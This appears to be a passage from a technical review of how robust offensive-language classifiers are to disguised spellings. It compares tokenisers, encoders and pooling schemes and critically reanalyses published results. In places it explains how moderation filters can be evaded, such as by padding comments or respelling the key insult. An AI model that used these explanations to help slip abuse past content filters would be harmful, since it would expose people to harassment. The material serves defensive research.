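Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets to preserve them. The archive gives later researchers a fixed baseline for those texts, but it has no scores for newly altered versions, and a search needs many such scores. Jigsaw stopped considering requests for new access in February 2026, but researchers who still have access can score their altered texts before the end of the year and save the results with the date and threshold.

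Moving to another hosted service can cause the same problem again. For example, OpenAI's moderation service offers its current model under a name ending in "latest", and the model behind that name may change. If a classifier's weights are public, researchers can keep the exact copy they tested and let others attack it years later.

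## Tokenisers and encoders

Text cleaning does not restore every disguised word, so some altered spellings reach the tokeniser and then the encoder. Each type of tokeniser and encoder handles an altered letter differently, but comparisons between types are hard to interpret because the models usually also differ in their training data or cleaning steps.

### One misspelling, several tokenisers

A word-level tokeniser looks up "mupp3t" as a whole word and finds no match. Subword tokenisers split it into pieces, and *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on LLM Tokenizers* (2026) describes three common kinds. Byte-pair encoding (BPE) builds its vocabulary by repeatedly merging the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols until it reaches a set size. A unigram tokeniser gives each piece a probability and picks the split that makes the text most likely. BERT's WordPiece tokeniser takes the longest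 matching piece each time.

To encode a new text, BPE applies its merges in the order in which it learned them. As *Broken Tokens?* (2025) explains, the same text therefore always produces the same tokens. Suppose the merges include "m" with "u", "p" with "e", "pe" with "t", and "mu" with "p". They turn "muppet" into "mup" and "pet". In "mupp3t", two of the four merges don't apply, and the second half stays as the single characters "p", "3" and "t".

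| Tokeniser | "muppet" | "mupp3t" | Tokens in "you're a clueless muppet" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word | muppet | [UNK] | 4 |
| Subword (invented BPE merges) | mup, pet | mup, p, 3, t | about 8 |
| Character | m, u, p, p, e, t | m, u, p, p, 3, t | 24 |
| Byte | 109, 117, 112, 112, 101, 116 | 109, 117, 112, 112, 51, 116 | 24 |

With characters or bytes, five of the six units stay the same. A byte tokeniser also never needs [UNK], because computers store all text as bytes and there are only 256 possible byte values.

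*When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026) measures how much changes to a text alter the output of five subword tokenisers. At a noise rate of 10%, editing words changed the token sequence by 9% to 11% of its length, and editing characters changed it by 66% to 86%. Much of this gap arises because character noise affects more words. If each character has a 10% chance of changing, about 41% of five-letter words change, compared with 10% when the noise applies to whole words. By that estimate, a misspelled word causes about 1.5 to 2.3 times as many token edits as a replaced one.

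*Broken Tokens?* gave language models ordinary text split into unusual tokens, with every letter unchanged, and found the models robust to this splitting. The harm from "mupp3t" must therefore come largely from the changed letter and from how rarely that spelling appears in the model's training data.

Bytes help less with Korean, because each syllable block is encoded as three bytes that do not correspond to its individual letters. The syllable 쓰 is encoded as 236, 147, 176. Adding a final consonant to make 쓸, as the COPY alteration does, changes only the last byte, to 184. Splitting 쓰 into ㅆ and ㅡ produces six bytes, none of which occurs in the original three. A byte-level model would have to learn from examples that the split and original forms are related, just as a subword model would.

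Longer sequences also require more computation. Self-attention compares each token with every token in the sequence, so 8 tokens need 64 comparisons and 24 tokens need 576. For a short comment, however, most of the computation happens in layers that process each token separately, so tripling the number of tokens increases total computation closer to threefold than ninefold.

Working with bytes adds some robustness. *Token-free Models for Sarcasm Detection* (2025) notes that the byte-level model ByT5 outperformed T5, its subword counterpart, on noisy text. In *TokSuite* (2025), which compares tokenisers on altered text in several languages but not on abuse, ByT5's tokeniser outperformed those of nine other models and produced the most tokens per word. However, the most robust tokeniser, with an average relative loss of 17%, had a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens learned from English alone. Models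 can therefore withstand altered spelling without working with bytes.

### How one altered token spreads

In a convolutional network with filters three tokens wide, an altered token changes only the three windows that contain it. The network then typically keeps only each filter's strongest response across the comment. The new spelling of "muppet" removes that response if the word produced it, and otherwise makes no difference to the filter.

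A recurrent network computes a state for each word from the word's vector x and the previous state:

hᵢ = σ(A·xᵢ + B·hᵢ₋₁)

An altered word therefore changes its own state and every state after it, though the effect can fade with distance. If each step preserved 80% of the effect, 11% would remain ten words later. In a bidirectional network, the states of earlier words change too.

Self-attention connects all tokens in a single step. For each pair of tokens it computes a score, turns the scores into weights that sum to 1, and mixes the tokens' vectors in those proportions:

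sᵢⱼ = xᵢᵀ W_Q W_Kᵀ xⱼ

zᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ W_V xⱼ, where aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ)

*On the Robustness of Self-Attentive Models* (Hsieh, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) argues that this design is robust, even though an altered word could disturb every other word's vector at once.

### What Hsieh and colleagues prove

If only word m changes, and its vector moves by Δ, then for any other word i only the score for word m changes, by xᵢᵀ W_Q W_Kᵀ Δ. This is the dot product of xᵢ with W_Q W_Kᵀ Δ, a vector that is the same for all i. If the word vectors point in many different directions, only a few can line up with that vector, so most of these scores barely change.

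The theorem makes this precise for word vectors spread uniformly over a sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions. If Δ is no longer than δ, then

average change in the score ≤ Cδ / √d

probability of a change of at least ε ≤ Cδ / (ε√d)

where C is the product of the norms (a measure of size) of W_Q and W_K. The √d appears because the squared coordinates of a unit vector sum to 1. Each one therefore averages 1/d, and a typical coordinate is no larger than 1/√d.

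For BERT's 768 dimensions, √d is about 27.7. With C and δ both equal to 1, the average change is at most 0.036, which is negligible. But C depends on training, and if it were 25, the bound would allow an average change of 0.9, enough to multiply one term in the weights by about 2.5.

The result covers only the attention scores of one layer with one attention head, not the classifier's label. Even if all the weights stay the same, the altered word contributes a changed vector to the mixture, and all of its own scores can change. The theorem also doesn't fit most misspellings, because it assumes that the number of tokens stays the same, while "mupp3t" becomes four tokens instead of two. No general guarantee fills these gaps. Havens, Araujo and colleagues, who study image models, note that standard self-attention is not globally Lipschitz, meaning that no single constant limits how much its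 output can change relative to a change in its input.

Hsieh and colleagues measured how much an attack that changed one word altered the vectors inside a model. The vectors moved by an average of 83% of their original length in an LSTM and 56% in BERT. In BERT, the change affected few positions after the first layer but spread to the whole sentence in later layers.

They then attacked classifiers that label Yelp reviews as positive or negative, using 100 reviews that all the models had labelled correctly. One of the models was a small BERT with three layers and no pre-training, which helps separate the effect of architecture from that of pre-training.

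| Attack success rate (Hsieh and colleagues) | LSTM | BERT | Small BERT, no pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms from a list | 27% | 6% | 15% |
| Random substitute for the word with least attention | 16% | 11% | 32% |
| Random substitute for the word with most attention | 62% | 17% | 35% |
| Greedy search, substitute close in meaning | 78% | 50% | 53% |

Under the greedy search, the small BERT resists attacks almost as well as the full one, so architecture seems to matter more there than pre-training. In the second row, however, the small BERT fails twice as often as the LSTM, which contradicts the paper's statement that attacks succeed less often against both BERT models than against the LSTM.

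The human ratings weaken the comparison further. Raters gave the original label to 69% of the reviews that the greedy search altered to attack BERT, but to only 52% of those it altered to attack the LSTM. If the rated reviews were all successful attacks, about 34% of attempts on BERT and 41% of attempts on the LSTM both fooled the model and kept the sentiment. The gap between the models then shrinks from 28 points to about 6, which is small for a sample of 100 reviews.

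### The Korean comparison

Yu and colleagues compared encoders on offensive language. They combined the Korean datasets KoLD and K-HATERS and used 80% of the comments for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. They altered only the test comments, so no model had trained on the alterations. In each test comment, they picked 30%, 60% or 90% of the words at random and altered each word using INSERT, COPY or DECOMPOSE, also chosen at random.

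The first BERT model below was pre-trained on cleaned Korean text and the second on noisy text such as online comments. The multilingual model uses the RoBERTa variant of the BERT design. DeBERTaV3 is a later transformer with a different pre-training task.

| Macro F1 (Yu and colleagues) | Unaltered | 30% | 60% | 90% | Relative drop at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM | 69.81 | 67.38 | 63.67 | 62.25 | 10.8% |
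| BiGRU | 66.91 | 64.26 | 60.52 | 58.48 | 12.6% |
| BERT, clean pre-training | 78.64 | 75.19 | 67.96 | 62.44 | 20.6% |
| BERT, noisy pre-training | 79.64 | 77.17 | 71.33 | 66.96 | 15.9% |
| Multilingual | 72.38 | 67.87 | 60.87 | 55.78 | 22.9% |
| DeBERTaV3 | 80.17 | 76.48 | 70.44 | 64.99 | 18.9% |

In Yu and colleagues' results, the multilingual BERT-based model falls below the BiLSTM at a 60% attack rate and below both recurrent models at 90%. This contradicts their statement that the BERT-based models outperformed the recurrent ones at every attack rate. At 90%, the BERT with clean pre-training leads the BiLSTM by only 0.19 points, down from almost 9 on unaltered text. The recurrent models' relative drops are small mostly because their scores were lower to begin with.

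The advantage of noisy over clean pre-training grows as the text is altered more, from 1.0 point on unaltered text to 2.0, 3.4 and 4.5 points at the three attack rates. This could be because the encoder was trained on misspellings. But a model pre-trained on comments usually also gets its vocabulary from them, so the cause may instead be that its tokeniser's vocabulary contains more of the odd spellings.

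#### Which errors increase

The paper also gives macro precision and recall. Together with the share of offensive comments, these are enough to work out how much abuse the models missed and how many false alarms they raised. That share is about 69% across the two datasets combined, if every K-HATERS comment outside the "normal" class counts as offensive. The error rates below, calculated with that share, reproduce the reported F1 scores to within 0.05 points.

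| Estimated from the macro scores of Yu and colleagues | Offensive comments flagged, unaltered → 90% | Harmless comments flagged, unaltered → 90% |
|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM | 87% → 92% | 50% → 69% |
| BERT, clean pre-training | 90% → 96% | 34% → 72% |
| BERT, noisy pre-training | 90% → 95% | 32% → 64% |
| Multilingual | 92% → 98% | 50% → 83% |
| DeBERTaV3 | 93% → 97% | 35% → 69% |

On this reading, the models flagged almost everything, so the alterations did not help abuse get past any of them, and F1 fell because of false alarms on altered harmless comments. The scores would fit equally well with the two classes swapped, but only if harmless comments were the large majority, which does not match the published make-up of the datasets.

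This is probably because a classifier that can no longer recognise the words defaults to the label that was more common in training, which here was "offensive". In OLID's training set, only a third of the tweets are offensive, and on most platforms the share is far lower, so the same uncertainty would probably make a classifier miss disguised abuse. The drops in the Korean scores show that the encoders lost information, but they are not attack success rates.

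### Two BERT systems with different results

NULI and vradivchev use the same type of encoder, but one withstood the greedy word-replacement attack of Rusert and colleagues much better than the other. On OLID, NULI lost an average of 26 points and vradivchev lost 37. The paper calls NULI the most robust of the learned classifiers and vradivchev the least.

The second half of that ranking is better supported than the first. The tweets prepared against NULI were the most effective overall, and NULI was the only target not tested on them. In pairwise comparisons on tweets prepared against the same surrogates, NULI still lost far less than vradivchev (20 points against 33), but slightly more than MIDAS (30.5 against 29) and more than Perspective (28.5 against 24.5). On SOLID, NULI lost an average of 44 points, also one more than either MIDAS or Perspective.

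Rusert and colleagues say the gap between the two BERT systems "most likely" comes from text cleaning, mainly because vradivchev deletes stop words. In "you're a clueless muppet", the words "you're a" suggest that an insult may follow. If cleaning removes them and the attacker replaces "muppet", little in the encoder's input still signals an insult.

This is plausible, and it fits the earlier test in which adding "love" hurt vradivchev but not NULI, since one added word makes up more of a shortened text. But Rusert and colleagues did not test stop-word removal separately, and the two systems come from different teams and differ in other cleaning steps. Retraining vradivchev with its stop words left in and no other changes would settle the question. For now, the comparison mainly shows that two classifiers with the same kind of encoder can differ more than a BERT system and an ensemble of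 older networks do.

### SWE2: letters and sounds for one word

Some classifiers use the spelling of words. *SWE2* (Mou, Ye and Lee, 2020) does this for a single "target" word in each message. It picks the word with the strongest sentiment. If no word stands out, it looks for one that differs by at most two characters from an entry in a list of hate terms, and if there is none, it picks a word at random.

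One small convolutional network processes the target word's letters and another processes its predicted pronunciation, so a respelling that sounds the same should produce similar values in the second network. One LSTM processes the words before the target and another the words after it. The classifier combines all four results.

Mou and colleagues altered one word per message in both hateful and harmless test messages by swapping, deleting or replacing characters. When they altered every message, SWE2's macro F1 fell from 0.953 to 0.902, while that of the best competing system, a CNN followed by a GRU, fell from 0.927 to 0.783.

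Removing parts of SWE2 shows that its robustness has little to do with letters or sounds:

| Macro F1 (Mou and colleagues) | No messages altered | Half of messages altered |
|---|---|---|
| Full SWE2 | 0.953 | 0.934 |
| Without letters | 0.928 | 0.923 |
| Without sounds | 0.931 | 0.926 |
| Without letters or sounds | 0.923 | 0.923 |
| Without the surrounding words | 0.863 | 0.821 |

The version without letters or sounds never receives the target word, and its score does not drop when half of the messages are altered. Adding letters and sounds raises the score by 3.0 points on ordinary text but by only 1.1 under attack, whereas a defence against misspelling would be expected to help more under attack. Most of the resistance therefore comes from ignoring the word that the attacker changes.

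Ignoring the key word works unusually well on the data Mou and colleagues used. They selected most of the harmless tweets by removing any with hate terms or negative sentiment, so the rest of a message is often enough to classify it. The attack also takes its words from the same list of hate terms that SWE2 uses. A classifier that ignored the key word would probably do much worse on a platform full of angry but permissible comments.

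### Perspective's byte-level model

*A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes the model that Jigsaw launched in December 2021 for ten new languages. The model takes bytes as input, and its Charformer design learns during training how to group them.

Each byte first becomes a vector. Charformer then forms candidate blocks of one to four neighbouring bytes and pools the vectors in each block. A linear layer scores the blocks, and the scores become four weights P for each position i, one per block size b. The position's new vector is the weighted sum of the block vectors X that cover it:

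x̂ᵢ = P₁,ᵢ·X₁,ᵢ + P₂,ᵢ·X₂,ᵢ + P₃,ᵢ·X₃,ᵢ + P₄,ᵢ·X₄,ᵢ

Finally, the model averages neighbouring positions in pairs, which halves the sequence before it reaches the transformer layers. In "mupp3t", the blocks that contain the 3 change most, and the blocks for "mu" stay nearly the same.

To test this design, Lees and colleagues replaced up to 50% of the letters in toxic and harmless English comments with readable substitutes from a hand-made table. None of the models had trained on such text. They performed about equally on unaltered comments, and all got worse as the replacement rate rose. The byte-level model did best at every rate above zero, ahead of the older Perspective model, a multilingual BERT, and the multilingual subword model mT5-small.

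The comparison with BERT is the most informative because both models were pre-trained on Jigsaw's collection of 4.6 billion comments and messages, which was also the source of BERT's vocabulary of 200,000 pieces. Different exposure to online spelling therefore can't easily explain the byte-level model's lead. The models still differ in depth and pre-training task.

Training on altered text removes most of the gap between the byte-level model and mT5-small. After both had trained on comments with 30% of the letters altered, the byte-level model reached an AUC of 86.0 and mT5-small reached 84.5. An operator who can predict the alterations would gain only 1.5 points from the byte-level design. The design offers no visible benefit for veiled abuse, where the spelling is normal. On a test of covert toxicity, the larger byte-level model and a subword model of similar size both scored 0.607, not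 far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

Speed was the main obstacle to using bytes in a live service. A plain byte-level model completed 18.3 training steps per second. Charformer, which shortens the sequences, raised this to 26.5, and removing the decoder, the half of the network that generates text, raised it to 32.9. In load tests, the 102-million-parameter version had a median response time of 45 milliseconds at 1,000 requests per second.

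Shortening the sequence may make a model somewhat less accurate on spelling. *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling* (Edman and Fraser, 2026) found that models compressing bytes into word-level units were consistently worse at manipulating characters than models that keep every byte throughout. Perspective's model only halves the sequence, and recognising a disguised insult is a different task from editing letters, so its loss of accuracy could be much smaller.

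### Recent tests on hate speech and related tasks

Newer tests on hate speech mostly use subword models, and character changes still do the most damage. *Multiclass Hate Speech Detection with RoBERTa-OTA* (2026) applied random noise to 3,000 tweets. Inserting characters at a rate of 15% lowered RoBERTa's F1 from 97.5 to 81.2. A version with an added graph network fell from 98.5 to 85.8. Replacing 30% of words with abbreviations lowered either model's F1 by less than a point. Because the noise was random, an attack that searched for the most vulnerable word would probably have done more damage.

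The type of alteration that hurts most can depend on the model and its training. When Yu and colleagues tested each type separately, inserted symbols and spaces did the least damage to their BERT. In *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity*, a HateBERT model trained on disguised Korean made the most errors on inserted symbols and emojis (36%) and on changed spacing and syllable structure (35%), and the fewest on respellings that keep the sound (27%).

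Older encoders also differ from one another in robustness, as *Adversarial Robustness in Smishing Detection* (2026) found for fraudulent text messages. Under heavy character disguise, two classifiers based on word counts failed almost completely, with degradation scores of 0.95 and 0.99, while a CNN combined with a BiLSTM scored 0.49. The gap was smaller under altered spacing, with scores of 0.89 and 0.91 against 0.72. The paper suggests that the BiLSTM can still use the words the attacker left alone. This is consistent with the results for SWE2, where surrounding words contributed more to robustness than the analysis of spelling did.

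## Pooling: how a classifier combines its tokens and layers

A BERT-type encoder produces one vector per token after each of its 12 layers. A comment of eight tokens plus [CLS] therefore yields 9 × 12 = 108 vectors, but the final linear layer accepts only one. The vectors can be arranged in a grid with a row for each layer and a column for each token. Token pooling combines the vectors in one row, usually the last. Layer-wise pooling combines vectors from one column, normally that of [CLS].

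Papers often use "pooling" for both combining tokens and combining layers, but the two address different problems. Token pooling affects how much one insult counts among many other words. Layer-wise pooling affects how much information from the early layers, which have processed the tokens least, reaches the final score directly.

### Combining the tokens of one layer

Write v₁, …, vₙ for the last-layer vectors of the n tokens and h for the pooled vector. The usual choices are:

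- [CLS]: h = v_CLS
- Mean: h = (v₁ + … + vₙ) / n
- Maximum: h[m] = max(v₁[m], …, vₙ[m]), separately for each of the 768 positions m
- Attention: h = a₁v₁ + … + aₙvₙ, where aᵢ = exp(u·vᵢ) / Σₖ exp(u·vₖ)

In attention pooling, the classifier learns a vector u during training. It gives more weight to tokens whose vectors point in a similar direction to u, and the weights sum to 1. Some models use the sum of the vectors, which is the mean without dividing by n.

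With mean pooling, the comment's score is the average of the scores that the linear layer would give to each token alone, because w·h + b is the average of w·vᵢ + b over all tokens. Attention pooling gives a weighted average of the same scores.

### Padding a comment and disguising a word

Suppose a comment has eight tokens. The offensive one scores 4.0, the seven harmless ones score −0.2 each, and the classifier flags the comment if the pooled score is at least 0. The writer can either add 14 harmless tokens or disguise the offensive token so that it scores −0.1. For attention pooling, assume a token's weight is proportional to exp(score).

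| Pooled score | Original comment | 14 harmless tokens added | Offensive token disguised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.33 | −0.01 | −0.19 |
| Maximum | 4.0 | 4.0 | −0.1 |
| Attention | 3.60 | 2.99 | −0.19 |

The original mean is (4.0 − 7 × 0.2) / 8. With 21 harmless tokens it becomes (4.0 − 21 × 0.2) / 22, which is just below the threshold, so the comment passes even though the insult is still spelled normally. The maximum does not change, because none of the added tokens scores above 4.0. Attention pooling is nearly as hard to dilute, since the comment would need more than 1,300 harmless tokens to score below 0.

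All three methods fail when the insult is disguised, because no token then scores above 0 and no average or maximum of the scores can reach the threshold. Pooling can preserve a strong signal among weak ones only if the tokeniser and encoder have kept that signal.

Taking the maximum also raises the risk of false alarms, because one misjudged token is enough to flag a comment. If each harmless token had a 0.1% chance of scoring above 0, independently of the others, a harmless comment of 8 tokens would trigger a false alarm 0.8% of the time, and one of 100 tokens 9.5% of the time.

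*Few-shot Hate Speech Detection Based on the MindSpore Framework* (2025) describes a detector that applies max pooling to the output of a convolutional network, and says this makes the model more robust to variation in the text. The example supports this claim for added words but not for disguised ones. The detector also takes the maximum within short windows and passes the results to recurrent layers, so a long harmless passage can still affect later processing.

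#### What the example leaves out

Real max pooling takes the largest value across tokens at each of the 768 positions, rather than comparing finished token scores, and the linear layer may give some positions a negative weight. Suppose a classifier uses only two positions, adding the first value and subtracting the second. If "muppet" has the values (4, 0), it scores 4 on its own. Adding a friendly word with the values (0, 5) makes the pooled vector (4, 5) and the score −1, so the friendly word cancels the insult.

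The example also leaves out that each token added to a transformer's input changes the vectors, and therefore the scores, of all the others. Fourteen friendly words around "muppet" could lower its score of 4.0 because the comment reads like teasing between friends, or raise it if the contrast makes the insult stand out.

A similar complication applies to the [CLS] vector, because the encoder builds it through repeated attention pooling, adding a weighted mixture of the other tokens in each layer. If [CLS] weighted eight tokens equally, each would get an eighth of the weight, and adding 14 more would reduce that to a twenty-second. A trained encoder can concentrate on the insult instead, which may be why adding "love" left NULI's recall unchanged. Finding out how much padding dilutes the insult in a real transformer therefore requires measurement.

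### Bounds on how far the pooled vector can move

A mathematical treatment of token pooling comes from Ennadir, Smirnov and colleagues (2025), in *Pool Me Wisely*. They consider two inputs that differ by at most ε and bound the probability that the pooled vectors differ by more than σ. For a transformer with one attention layer, the bound has the form

γ = g · K · ε / σ

where K depends on the encoder and is the same for every pooling method, while g depends on the method and the number of tokens n. The table gives g for the two comment lengths in the example, with vectors of d = 768 numbers.

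| Pooling (Ennadir and colleagues) | g | 8 tokens | 22 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1/√n | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| A single token, such as [CLS] | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Maximum | √min(n, d) | 2.8 | 4.7 |
| Sum | √n | 2.8 | 4.7 |

The factors for the mean and the sum are the lengths of their weight vectors. The mean gives each of the n tokens a weight of 1/n, so its factor is √(n × 1/n²) = 1/√n. The sum gives each token a weight of 1, so its factor is √n. The maximum is not a weighted sum, so this calculation doesn't apply to it. In each dimension, the maximum can't change by more than the largest change in any one token. Adding up these changes over all dimensions gives a factor of √min(n, d), which equals the sum's factor for any comment shorter than 768 tokens.

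Ennadir and colleagues conclude that mean pooling smooths out small disturbances, while sum pooling and sometimes max pooling amplify them. When they added random noise to inputs, the output moved much further with sum pooling than with mean pooling, which supports their conclusion about those two methods.

This doesn't make a classifier with sum pooling easier to fool. The sum is n times the mean, so it moves n times as far, but its score is also n times as large. In the example, the sum of the token scores is 2.6 before the padding and −0.2 after it, so it gives the same decisions as the mean. Distances between pooled vectors need to be compared with the distance to the threshold.

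The bound also doesn't apply to padding, because it requires both inputs to have the same number of tokens. For the mean, the pooling factor shrinks as the number of tokens n grows, but K grows with n too, so longer comments aren't necessarily safer. If every weight matrix had norm 1, every input vector had length at most 1, and the layer were the size of BERT's, K would be about 37 for 8 tokens and 85 for 22. The full bound for the mean would then rise from 13ε/σ to 18ε/σ.

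The bounds multiply across layers, so twelve layers with K = 37 would give a factor above 10¹⁸. A bound on a probability is uninformative once it exceeds 1. The theorem can therefore be used to rank worst cases, but it is far too loose to guarantee any particular decision.

#### Results on text

Ennadir and colleagues also compared pooling methods on unattacked text. They kept the pre-trained encoder fixed and trained only a final layer and any pooling weights.

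| Accuracy, % (Ennadir and colleagues) | BERT, tweets | BERT, Banking | Llama 3 8B, Banking |
|---|---|---|---|
| [CLS] or last token | 67.6 | 77.2 | 45.1 |
| Mean | 69.3 | 85.1 | 87.6 |
| Sum | 65.4 | 83.9 | 83.0 |
| Maximum | 67.1 | 80.8 | 75.3 |
| Learned weight for each position | 69.6 | 85.0 | 88.9 |
| Attention | 69.5 | 86.6 | 51.1 |

With BERT, mean pooling beats [CLS] on both datasets, by 1.7 and 8.0 points. The comparison probably puts [CLS] at a disadvantage, because the encoder was fixed and couldn't learn to gather the information the task needs into that vector. Offensive language classifiers such as NULI normally train the encoder as well, and Ennadir and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study that case.

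Attention pooling in their tests is more elaborate than the formula above, and it can be unstable. With Llama 3 it scored 51.1%, with a standard deviation of 34.3 points across five runs, compared with 0.3 for mean pooling. When the model learned one weight for each position, the weights were nearly equal for text classification, so the result was close to mean pooling.

#### An attack on images

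Ennadir and colleagues tested a vision transformer's robustness to attacks on photographs instead of text, using two collections of small images, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The attack, the Fast Gradient Sign Method, calculates whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the model's error, then moves every value by a fixed step in that direction. The table gives success rates for steps of 3 and 8 on a scale of 255.

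| Attack success rate, % (Ennadir and colleagues) | CIFAR-10, step 3 | CIFAR-10, step 8 | CIFAR-100, step 3 | CIFAR-100, step 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [CLS] | 18.6 | 29.4 | 34.3 | 44.0 |
| Mean | 18.9 | 28.2 | 32.4 | 41.4 |
| Sum | 10.9 | 10.9 | 20.7 | 20.7 |
| Maximum | 20.3 | 26.0 | 31.8 | 38.1 |
| Learned weight for each position | 16.9 | 25.6 | 31.6 | 40.5 |
| Attention | 13.9 | 14.4 | 29.5 | 32.9 |

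Sum pooling has one of the worst theoretical bounds but the lowest attack success rate in every column. Mean pooling, which should smooth out the attack, does about as well as [CLS]. Ennadir and colleagues take the differences as confirmation that pooling affects robustness, but the methods' ranking does not match the order of the theorem's bounds.

The sum's results are also suspicious, because a larger step hardly changes them. This is probably because adding up many vectors produces very large scores, at which the error no longer responds measurably to small changes in the pixels. The attack then has no direction to follow and leaves the image unchanged. If so, the attack fails only because it can't get the information it relies on, and an attack that searches by trial and error might do much better.

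Even a clear result on images would be weak evidence about disguised insults, because letters can't be changed in tiny steps as pixels can. A more useful test would be to train the same offensive language classifier with [CLS], mean, maximum and attention pooling, then compare the four versions on padded and misspelled comments.

### Combining the layers

Yu and colleagues tested pooling across layers, rather than tokens, on disguised offensive text. They suggest that the last layer mainly captures whether a text is offensive, while the early layers stay closer to the tokens. If so, a classifier that uses both early and last layers should cope better with altered text than one that uses only the last layer's [CLS] vector.

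The way a transformer builds the [CLS] vector makes this plausible. Before the first layer, the vector is the same for every comment. The first layer mixes in information from the other tokens, whose vectors do not yet reflect their context, so the result resembles a weighted average of the individual token vectors. By each later layer, the vectors already depend on one another, and an altered token has had more chances to affect the rest.

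Write c₁, …, c₁₂ for the [CLS] vectors after the 12 layers. The four schemes are:

- Mean: h = (c₁ + … + c₁₂) / 12
- Maximum: h[m] = max(c₁[m], …, c₁₂[m]) for each position m
- Softmax-weighted: h = α₁c₁ + … + α₁₂c₁₂, where αᵢ = exp(wᵢ) / Σₖ exp(wₖ)
- First plus last: h = c₁ + c₁₂

Only the softmax-weighted scheme adds parameters to learn, the 12 numbers wᵢ. They all start at 0, so the scheme initially computes the mean.

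If the classification layer is linear, first-plus-last pooling adds two scores, because w·(c₁ + c₁₂) = w·c₁ + w·c₁₂. Suppose a disguise lowers the last layer's contribution from 1.4 to −0.3. If the first layer still contributes 0.4, the total is 0.1 and the classifier still flags the comment, ignoring the constant b. But the first layer can use only what the tokeniser has preserved. If the tokeniser has replaced the insult with [UNK], c₁ contains no trace of the original word and can help only through the surrounding words.

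*MaxPoolBERT* (2025) defines a related maximum over the [CLS] vectors of the last k layers. With k = 12, this is the maximum used by Yu and colleagues, but a small k leaves out the early layers their argument depends on. The definition can also include other tokens' vectors, which would pool over layers and tokens in one step.

### What the schemes gained

The table shows macro F1 in the Korean test, averaged over the three attack rates (30%, 60% and 90%). The averages for the mean and softmax-weighted schemes in the last two columns are calculated from the separate results.

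| Average macro F1 under attack (Yu and colleagues) | BERT, clean pre-training | BERT, noisy pre-training | DeBERTaV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 68.52 | 71.82 | 70.63 |
| Mean | 69.13 | 70.98 | 70.23 |
| Maximum | 68.51 | 74.08 | 69.89 |
| Softmax-weighted | 69.86 | 72.26 | 70.19 |
| First plus last | 71.24 | 73.57 | 70.78 |

First plus last is the only scheme that improves all three models, though DeBERTaV3 gains just 0.15 points. The BERT with clean pre-training gains 2.72 points, roughly a quarter of the 10 or so points it had lost on average to the alterations. Taking the maximum makes no difference to this model but improves the one with noisy pre-training by 2.26 points.

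The larger gains come mainly on heavily altered text. For the BERT with clean pre-training, first-plus-last pooling adds 0.6 points on unaltered comments and 1.8, 3.3 and 3.1 points at the three attack rates. With noisy pre-training, maximum pooling adds 0.6 points on unaltered comments and 0.4, 2.3 and 4.1 points at those rates. First-plus-last pooling lowers DeBERTaV3's score by 0.6 points at the 30% rate and raises it by 0.8 at 90%.

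First-plus-last pooling brought the BERT with clean pre-training to the same average as an ensemble of both BERT models (71.24 against 71.23), which needs about twice the computation. It also came close to the plain BERT with noisy pre-training, trailing by about 0.1 points at the lower two rates and by 1.5 at the highest. Yu and colleagues describe the two as comparable, which is fair except for the most heavily altered comments.

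When each family of alterations was tested separately at the 60% rate, first plus last gained 1.9 points on INSERT, 2.0 on COPY and 2.4 on DECOMPOSE. All three gains are smaller than the 3.3 points on the mixture, even though the mixture contains only these alterations. Combining several types in one sentence may especially harm the plain model, or the random choice of altered words may have happened to favour first plus last.

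#### Fewer false alarms, but no more abuse caught

A classifier with a higher macro F1 does not necessarily catch more disguised abuse. How much it catches can be estimated from its macro precision and recall, as in the comparison of encoders, by assuming that 69% of the test comments are offensive.

| Estimated from the macro scores of Yu and colleagues | Offensive comments flagged, unaltered → 90% | Harmless comments flagged, unaltered → 90% |
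|---|---|---|
| BERT, clean pre-training, last layer only | 90% → 96% | 34% → 72% |
| BERT, clean pre-training, first plus last | 87% → 95% | 28% → 67% |
| BERT, noisy pre-training, last layer only | 90% → 95% | 32% → 64% |
| BERT, noisy pre-training, maximum | 89% → 91% | 29% → 51% |

On this estimate, both schemes catch slightly fewer offensive comments than the plain model, and raise the F1 score only because they flag fewer harmless ones. This is useful, especially for people whose ordinary comments contain odd spellings, but a defence against evasion is meant to catch insults that would otherwise get through.

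With clean pre-training, the model with first-plus-last pooling also flags less of the unaltered text. Part of its advantage could therefore come from flagging less in general, which helps in a test where the main error is flagging too much. Raising the plain model's threshold might have a similar effect. Comparing the models at the same false alarm rate, or by a threshold-free measure such as AUC, would test this, but Yu and colleagues report only macro precision, recall and F1.

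Max pooling on the noisily pre-trained BERT is harder to explain this way. It flags almost as much as the plain model on unaltered text but much less on heavily altered text, so it seems to reduce the drift towards flagging everything.

### The cosine weights

If the first and last layers are the useful ones, the layers next to them might help too. Yu and colleagues tested this by changing the starting values of the softmax-weighted scheme. Their "down-up" version follows a cosine curve that is high at both ends and low in the middle, while "up-down" reverses it. With the layers evenly spaced along the curve, the starting values are

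down-up: wᵢ = cos(2π(i − 1)/11)

up-down: wᵢ = −cos(2π(i − 1)/11)

Down-up and up-down both did worse than using the last layer alone. Their average F1 scores under attack were 68.12 and 67.07, compared with 68.52 for the plain model and 69.86 for the version whose weights all start at 0.

Down-up beat up-down, which fits the idea that the outer layers matter more than the middle ones. But if that idea is right, down-up should also have beaten equal starting weights, and it scored 1.7 points lower. Yu and colleagues conclude that some layers near the ends must be harmful and that only the first and last are really useful. They did not try other pairs, such as the second layer plus the last, which would have tested this more directly.

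Down-up pooling may have failed for the simpler reason that it favors the first and last layers much less than its curve suggests. After the softmax, those two layers get about 16% of the weight each, which leaves about two thirds for the other ten. First-plus-last pooling ignores those ten completely.

#### Weights that could hardly change

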